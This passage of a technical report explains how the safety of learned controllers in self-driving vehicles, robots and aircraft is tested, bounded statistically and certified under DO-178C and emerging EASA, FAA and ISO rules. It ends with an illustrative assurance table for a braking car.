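*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, which uses rules and optimisation. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random noise. With noise chosen by adaptive stress testing, it crashed in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, caused nine crashes in 300 runs, with noise that was much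 more likely to occur. In four of those crashes, the truck could no longer have braked hard enough to avoid a collision.

The 94.6 per cent measures how well the search works. The evidence about the truck's failure rate comes from the random runs, which put it below 0.15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence for this manoeuvre and noise model. The search adds examples of failures that engineers can study and fix. A search that finds no failures does not guarantee that none exist, because it may have tested the wrong cases. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) makes the same point about stress tests in aviation.

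### Designing from samples

The *scenario approach* uses random samples to choose a design as well as to test it. For example, an engineer could set the gap at which the braking car's guard intervenes by recording the stopping distance in 2,995 random runs and using the longest distance. She can then be 95 per cent confident that the car will need a longer gap in fewer than one run in 1,000.

The general theorem covers designs with d adjustable numbers, chosen by solving a convex problem whose solution satisfies all N sampled conditions. If V is the probability that the design violates a new condition, then

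$$\Pr(V>\varepsilon)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom Ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With d = 1, the right-hand side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is the zero-failure formula again. A design with more adjustable numbers requires more samples, because it can fit the particular samples used to choose it. According to *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026), at most d of the sampled conditions determine the solution of a convex problem. For ε = 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, a quadratic Lyapunov function with three entries needs about 630 sampled states, and one with 78 entries, for a twelve-state quadrotor, needs about 9,300.

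Training a whole neural network isn't a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) instead trains a controller and its certificate in the usual way, then uses a linear program to recompute some of the certificate's parameters. The result satisfies the certificate's conditions in all but a small fraction of states. But a trajectory visits many states, so every trajectory might pass through some where the conditions fail. The method's bound on the chance of reaching the goal safely therefore assumes that the conditions hold in those states too.

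### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose a drone makes 99 test flights, and for each the engineer records its greatest distance from the planned path. She takes the 95th smallest of these distances as the bound. If the next flight resembles the others, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 95 per cent. In general, for n test runs and a permitted error rate δ, the bound is the k-th smallest value, with

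$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

The proof requires no model of the drone and no assumption about how the distances are distributed, but it does require the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Whole flights can meet this condition but successive moments of one flight don't, so *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) treats each complete trajectory as one sample.

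The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of test flights the engineer might have made. For about one set in twenty, the bound covers less than 91 per cent of future flights. A stronger form of guarantee adds a separate confidence level that the bound from a given set reaches its stated coverage, much like the confidence in the zero-failure formula. A bound for 99.9 per cent of flights still requires at least 999 test flights.

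Reachability analysis can use such bounds instead of a set of images, as it did for the taxiing aircraft in the fifth section. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction to bound a neural network's errors in interpreting sensor data, and the resulting reachable sets contain the true trajectory with high probability.

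Conformal prediction can also set the alarm threshold of a failure monitor. If the engineer calibrates the threshold on successful runs, the guarantee limits false alarms in later successful runs, but not how many failures the monitor misses. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies monitors that read the internal signals of large robot models working from images and instructions. A new camera view or unfamiliar wording makes later runs differ from the calibration runs, so the guarantee no longer holds. In experiments, training the monitor on deliberately altered images and instructions made it more reliable under such changes, but this doesn't restore the guarantee.

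### When the estimate misleads

All these guarantees assume that the machine faces the same distribution of conditions in use as in testing. If no kind of run becomes more than c times as frequent, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of c. Suppose 1 per cent of a car's test drives were on ice, and it is then used where 20 per cent of drives are. If all the failures in testing happened on ice, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent could become 2 per cent.

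Simulators add their own errors. Liu and colleagues fed Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so their estimate leaves out crashes caused by camera or radar errors. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports that a guarded robot succeeded in 61.1 per cent of its real runs, a lower rate than in simulation, and attributes the drop mainly to drift in the position tracker and noise in the actuators. With only 18 real runs, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 39 and 80 per cent, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The robot had no collisions in these runs, but that is compatible with a collision rate of 15 per cent.

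Changing the controller also weakens the evidence. The Autoware tests exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and the developers repaired it. Strictly speaking, the 3,500 laps are evidence about the version before the repair. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only another long period without failures can show that it hasn't. Retraining a network may change all of its weights, so the case for restarting the tests after retraining is at least as strong.

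The controller itself can change the distribution. Suppose a program predicts the movements of nearby cars to within a metre in 99 per cent of recorded drives. A controller that relies on this bound may drive closer to other cars, and their drivers may then react in ways the recordings don't contain. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) handles this by dividing the states into regions and enlarging the error bound in each. The amount added depends on an assumed limit on how quickly the errors change from one state to the next.

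A controller can have a low average failure rate even if it nearly always fails in one situation. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that the car crashes every time it meets fog, if fog occurs in one drive in 1,000. In a separate set of tests weighted towards risky situations, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of cases where the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but in none where the pedestrian used one. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *SafeStage* (2026) found that robots had broken a safety requirement in 71 per cent of the runs in which they completed their task, which a success rate alone would not show.

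### A test record or a proof

Suppose one car controller has passed 2,995 random test runs, which supports a success rate of 99.9 per cent, and another has a safety proof based on a model that may be wrong. For a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day, the test record still allows ten failures a day. The proof rules out failures while its assumptions hold, so, barring mistakes in the proof, the failure rate is at most the rate at which those assumptions are false. If the brakes deliver less than the assumed 6 m/s² on one trip in 100, the proof alone guarantees only a 99 per cent success rate, and the test record is better evidence. If the proof assumes only 3 m/s² and the brakes fall short of that on one trip in a million, the proof is much stronger evidence.

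The proof also makes testing easier, because it shows what to measure. An engineer can deliberately brake on hundreds of different roads and measure how far the deceleration stays above the limit, whereas a random drive rarely comes close to a crash. A proof is better evidence when the required failure rate is too low to measure by testing, or when an attacker may choose the inputs and can deliberately supply rare ones. Tests on the real machine are better when nobody can describe the inputs or model the surroundings reliably, and when people can accept an occasional failure. They also reveal effects that the model leaves out. If the machine fails under conditions that the proof is supposed to cover, either the model or the proof is wrong.

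Some studies prove part of a safety or stability claim and estimate the rest by random sampling. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) trains a network to imitate an optimising controller. A theorem shows that the loop is stable if the imitation error stays below a limit, and random runs give a lower bound on the probability that it does. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) studies controllers that work from images. It draws 2,000 random starting states and uses α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the system stays safe from each one for a fixed number of steps. If all 2,000 attempts succeeded, the share of starting states without such a proof would be below 0.15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

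## Putting the evidence before a regulator

Before an aircraft with a new controller may carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince an aviation authority, usually the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). For conventional software, the manufacturer normally follows a standard that both authorities accept, called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. A neural network can meet some of the standard's objectives almost automatically, but meeting them this way is little evidence of safety.

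### What conventional software has to show

DO-178C grades software by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for catastrophic failures, to which the one-in-a-billion target applies. Level B is for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

Many of the objectives concern the chain from requirements to tests. If the pendulum were an aircraft, a high-level requirement might be that the rod returns to upright from rest at any lean up to 18 degrees. A low-level requirement would give the control law, u = −θ − 0.5ω, clipped at 0.2 newton metres. A few lines of code would compute it, and a test would confirm that a lean of 0.1 radians and a velocity of 0.1 radians per second produce a command of −0.15 newton metres. *Traceability* means that an assessor can trace every requirement to code and a test, and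 every line of code back to a requirement. Engineers also test how the software handles equipment failures and invalid inputs, as Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Three tests are enough for level A: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn. If the tests never reach some line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

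All this evidence shows that the code meets its requirements. Flight-law clearance assesses whether the control law itself is good. The Gripen's oscillation came from its control law, so even perfectly coded software would have reproduced it.

A supplement called DO-333 lets manufacturers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proofs. They have to justify every assumption and show that the proof method is sound. They still have to run some tests on the actual flight computer, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the processor. Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests, so aviation authorities have seen formal methods before.

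### When the behaviour is in the weights

Tests can achieve full structural coverage of a neural-network controller and still miss a fault, as the pendulum controller with the faulty neuron shows. Its code computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero, so its only decision is whether a result is negative. A test with the rod at rest and leaning 0.4 radians executes every statement, and a second test at 0.6 radians takes the other branch of that decision. The commands are −0.4 and −0.3, both in the right direction. The two tests complete the coverage, but neither reveals that the controller lets the rod fall when it starts at 0.68 radians (39 degrees).

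A larger network runs the same few lines of code more often. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Counting patterns of on and off neurons would be more informative, but even a small network has too many patterns to test.

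Traceability fails for a related reason. An engineer can explain that the pendulum's rate gain is 0.5 to provide the damping that the hinge lacks, but nobody can give such a reason for a single weight in a network of ten thousand. Ribeiro notes that the combination of weights determines the actions, not the individual weights. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the broader point that conventional techniques assume the designer can explain every aspect of the design.

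A neural network still needs requirements, but they have to describe its inputs and outputs instead of its internal steps. This works for a collision-avoidance network with five physical inputs, but works badly for a network that steers from camera images, since nobody can write down which images show a runway.

DO-178C is still useful for the program that runs the network. Tests and reviews can show that the flight computer multiplies and adds the stored weights correctly. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that training usually happens on powerful computers with different software, so the manufacturer also has to show that the network behaves the same way on the flight computer. The pendulum controller that loses its command in 32-bit arithmetic would fail that check.

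Formal proof arguably matters more here, because a network verifier covers every input in a region, which no coverage measure does. In principle the manufacturer could offer such a proof under DO-333, but the manufacturer would have to defend the verifier's soundness, and most verifiers in the 2026 competition had results marked incorrect.

### The rules at the end of 2026

No authority has a finished set of rules for learned components in aircraft. The main documents are at different stages:

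| Document | Latest known status | Learning it covers | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | guidance, not binding | training before use, on examples with known answers | initially nothing at level A or B |
| EASA's first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | comments closed in March 2026, replies pending in September | supervised and unsupervised learning | systems that assist people or work with them |
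| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | draft, comments closed in August 2026 | adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | extends to advanced automation |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE | draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 | training before use, on examples with known answers | nothing above level C |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | strategy, with case-by-case approval | trained networks that stay fixed in service | starts with low-risk uses |

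*Supervised learning* fits a network to examples with known answers, as when the ACAS Xu networks learned to imitate a table. In *reinforcement learning*, the network learns by trial and error from a score, usually in a simulator. Many learned flight controllers come from reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 does not cover. A racing drone's network trained this way is therefore excluded, whatever its test record. A second network trained to imitate it might qualify as supervised, though an assessor would surely ask where the examples came from.

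The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which adapts while operating. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA will at first approve only fixed networks. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's reason, which is that adaptation may degrade performance and weaken the original safety profile. EASA's initial acceptance and the draft standard likewise cover only training that ends before use.

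#### EASA

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal aims to provide specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that a second proposal, then planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. On 10 September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal.

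EASA (2026) says that the June concept paper also covers operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. The paper is proposed guidance, so a manufacturer can't yet rely on it for approval.

EASA's earlier guidance asks for evidence of *generalisation*, meaning that the network performs well on inputs it did not see in training. One objective calls for bounds expressed as numbers. A textbook bound shows the difficulty. If training could have produced any of H different networks from n independent examples, then with 95 per cent confidence the chosen network's true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by at most

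$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln H+\ln 20}{2n}} .$$

The racing network's 10,180 parameters, stored with 32 bits each, allow 2³²⁵⁷⁶⁰ possible networks. Keeping the difference between measured and actual average error below one percentage point would take about 1.1 billion training examples. With a separate test set, the network is fixed before the test begins, so H, the number of possible networks, is 1 and about 15,000 examples are enough. Tighter bounds based on training data exist, but for a large network a separate test set is usually the practical choice. Both calculations limit only the average error under conditions like those in the test.

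EASA treats formal methods as promising but not yet routine. Bezzecchi and colleagues list proofs about neural networks and runtime monitors among the methods EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence. EASA (2026) suggests, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changed data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Such monitoring might catch a gradual change across a fleet, but unlike a runtime guard, it does not have to act within a tenth of a second.

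For operations without a human, the June draft does seem to contain something closer to a guard. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the opening chapters, describes an independent oversight system that replaces the person watching. It also reports that EASA expects the manufacturer to declare the conditions in which the system may operate and to limit the remaining uncertainty, rather than to verify every behaviour exhaustively.

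EASA's September paper also includes the principle that an AI tool may not need formal approval if its output is fully and independently verified. A language model that writes proofs for a small, trusted checker to verify would meet that condition.

#### The joint standard

SAE and EUROCAE are writing ED-324 as a companion to the existing software and hardware standards. Engineers would first show that the trained network meets its requirements, then that the flight computer reproduces that network. DO-178C would still govern the code. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require was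 due in June 2027.

The cap at level C excludes software whose failure alone could bring down an aircraft, which includes most primary flight control software. The usual rules for aircraft systems sometimes allow a lower level for one component if an independent component developed to level A can contain its failures, so a level C network inside a level A guard could formally satisfy the cap. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA gives a learned component no reduction merely for being part of a larger system. The manufacturer would therefore have to prove that the guard contains every failure.

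#### The FAA

The FAA prefers to work from individual applications, and its general principle is to use existing requirements unless they prove inadequate. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, tested this approach with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the network, its training data, its operating conditions and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing what evidence would show compliance. The agreement is a useful precedent, but a poor altitude recommendation wastes some fuel, which is far less serious than the loss of the aircraft that a poor elevator command can cause.

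The FAA also has a reservation about the joint standard, which it thinks emphasises the development process over the finished network. Emphasising process is reasonable, and DO-178C does so too, because nobody can test level A software for a billion hours. But the FAA's concern is also reasonable, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can follow the same documented process and produce different networks, only one of which is installed on the aircraft.

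The FAA would have manufacturers state requirements for six characteristics of the network itself, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, and its *sensitivity*, the change in output for a given change in input. Statistical testing suits the first two. Sensitivity over a whole region is closely related to the Lipschitz constant discussed in the third section, so the programs that bound that constant could supply evidence about sensitivity.

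### Process plants and road vehicles

In chemical plants, the IEC 61511 standard governs safety functions such as a trip that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues from the European particle-physics laboratory, notes that the current standard does not consider neural networks for these functions. The standard treats ordinary process control separately, so a network can regulate a temperature while a conventional trip protects the plant, which is essentially the Simplex arrangement.

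The network's quality still matters when the plant has a trip. Suppose the trip fails on one demand in a hundred. An accident should then occur about once in 5,000 years if the network drives the plant to the limit once in fifty years, but about once in a hundred years if it does so every year.

CERN has a neural network for regulating a cooling tower, trained to imitate a slower optimising controller. In earlier work there, Lopez and colleagues checked properties of the network's inputs and outputs, including whether it can command fan speeds in a given range. A verifier checks claims about all inputs, so they have it check the opposite claim, that every permitted input gives a fan speed outside the range. A counterexample is an input that produces a speed inside the range, which shows that the network can use the fan as intended. It does not show that the water stays below a given temperature,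 because that depends on the tower's response over time.

Fink and colleagues also describe how a safety requirement becomes something a program can check. A safety engineer identifies the hazard, a control engineer turns it into a limit such as a maximum temperature, and a specialist in formal methods encodes the limit for the verifier. They expect this process to take several rounds, because the three experts often use the same words to mean different things.

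Car manufacturers have a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. It recommends formal methods for high-risk systems, according to Fink and colleagues. But slides by Critical Systems Labs quote its statement that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible. Each manufacturer has to construct an assurance argument for its own project. Any method in this report could support that argument, and whoever has to judge it has a difficult task. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers whether the system carries out its specification correctly, and another, ISO 21448, covers whether that specification is safe enough. The car that hit the obstacle on a slippery road, because its guard assumed better brakes, would have met the first standard but not the second.

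### Learned controllers on real machines

Learned controllers have already run on real hardware, mostly where a failure could be tolerated. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion machine that holds hot gas in place with magnets. The network commanded 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In October 2025, a team at the University of Würzburg used a learned controller to turn InnoCube, a small satellite, in orbit.

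| Machine | What the network controlled | What the operators relied on |
|---|---|---|
| TCV tokamak | magnetic coils that shape the plasma | training in simulation; a conventional controller started each plasma |
| InnoCube satellite | the satellite's orientation | training in simulation, then a trial in orbit |
| Racing drone | four motors | simulation and repeated flights |
| X-62A aircraft | flight manoeuvres | limits on the experimental software, and safety pilots |

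None of these examples sets a precedent for passenger aircraft. A lost plasma ends an experiment and a lost drone ends a race.

Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, reports that New Zealand's aviation authority had completed a software review of two parts of Merlin's autonomous flight system, the flight-control computer and the communication system. The machine learning he describes is in the communication system, which interprets air traffic control's spoken instructions and turns them into flight commands, so a misheard altitude could send the aircraft to the wrong height. He mentions no learned part in the flight-control computer, so the review is not evidence that an authority has accepted a neural-network controller. Merlin and the authority have agreed on what evidence the communication system will need, but the autonomous flight system as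 a whole is not yet certified.

### An assurance table for the braking car

An assessor usually receives an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. AMLAS is an established method for building these arguments for machine learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding.

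The car from the section on runtime guards is a suitable small example. Its guard allows for all three problems listed there (weak brakes, slow brakes and a distance reading that is too long), so at 20 m/s it intervenes 78 metres from a stationary obstacle. The test results below are invented to show what a completed table looks like.

| Claim | Method | Assumption | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
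| If the guard intervenes on time, the car stops before the obstacle | proof in differential dynamic logic | obstacle stands still; brakes and sensor stay within their limits | proof checked by a small program | moving obstacles, cyclists from the side |
| The brakes reach 3 m/s² within 0.3 s | random braking tests | test roads, loads and tyres match those in use | 2,995 tests, no shortfall | ice; wear after the tests |
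| The distance reading is at most 2 m too long | comparison with surveyed distances | test weather and obstacles match those in use | 2,995 approaches, no larger error | obstacles of a kind the tests left out |
| The guard's code computes the right formula in time | code proof, timing analysis, tests on the car's computer | compiler and processor work correctly | traced requirements, full coverage, proof including rounding | hardware faults |
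| The network cannot block or delay the guard | separate processor and memory, deliberate fault injection | no other shared component can fail both | guard acted in every injected fault | common power supply |
| The guard rarely brakes without need | replay of recorded drives | recorded drives resemble future ones | one intervention per 1,000 trips | drivers may behave differently around this car |

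No row contains a claim that the network drives well, because the stopping proof holds whatever the network commands. But the network's behaviour still affects the risk, because it affects how often the guard intervenes. The braking and distance tests each support a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Together they support a rate below two in 1,000 interventions with at least 90 per cent confidence, provided the tests resemble the conditions in which the guard intervenes. At one intervention per 1,000 trips, an assumption could fail up to twice per million trips. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day could then have about seven such failures a year, though not all of them would end in a collision.

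If the manufacturer retrains the network and the new version approaches obstacles so aggressively that the guard intervenes ten times as often, the fleet could have 73 failures a year, even though the stopping proof, the code and the brakes are unchanged. The manufacturer would therefore have to measure the intervention rate after every retraining, and repeat the braking and distance tests if the new network also triggers the guard in different conditions.
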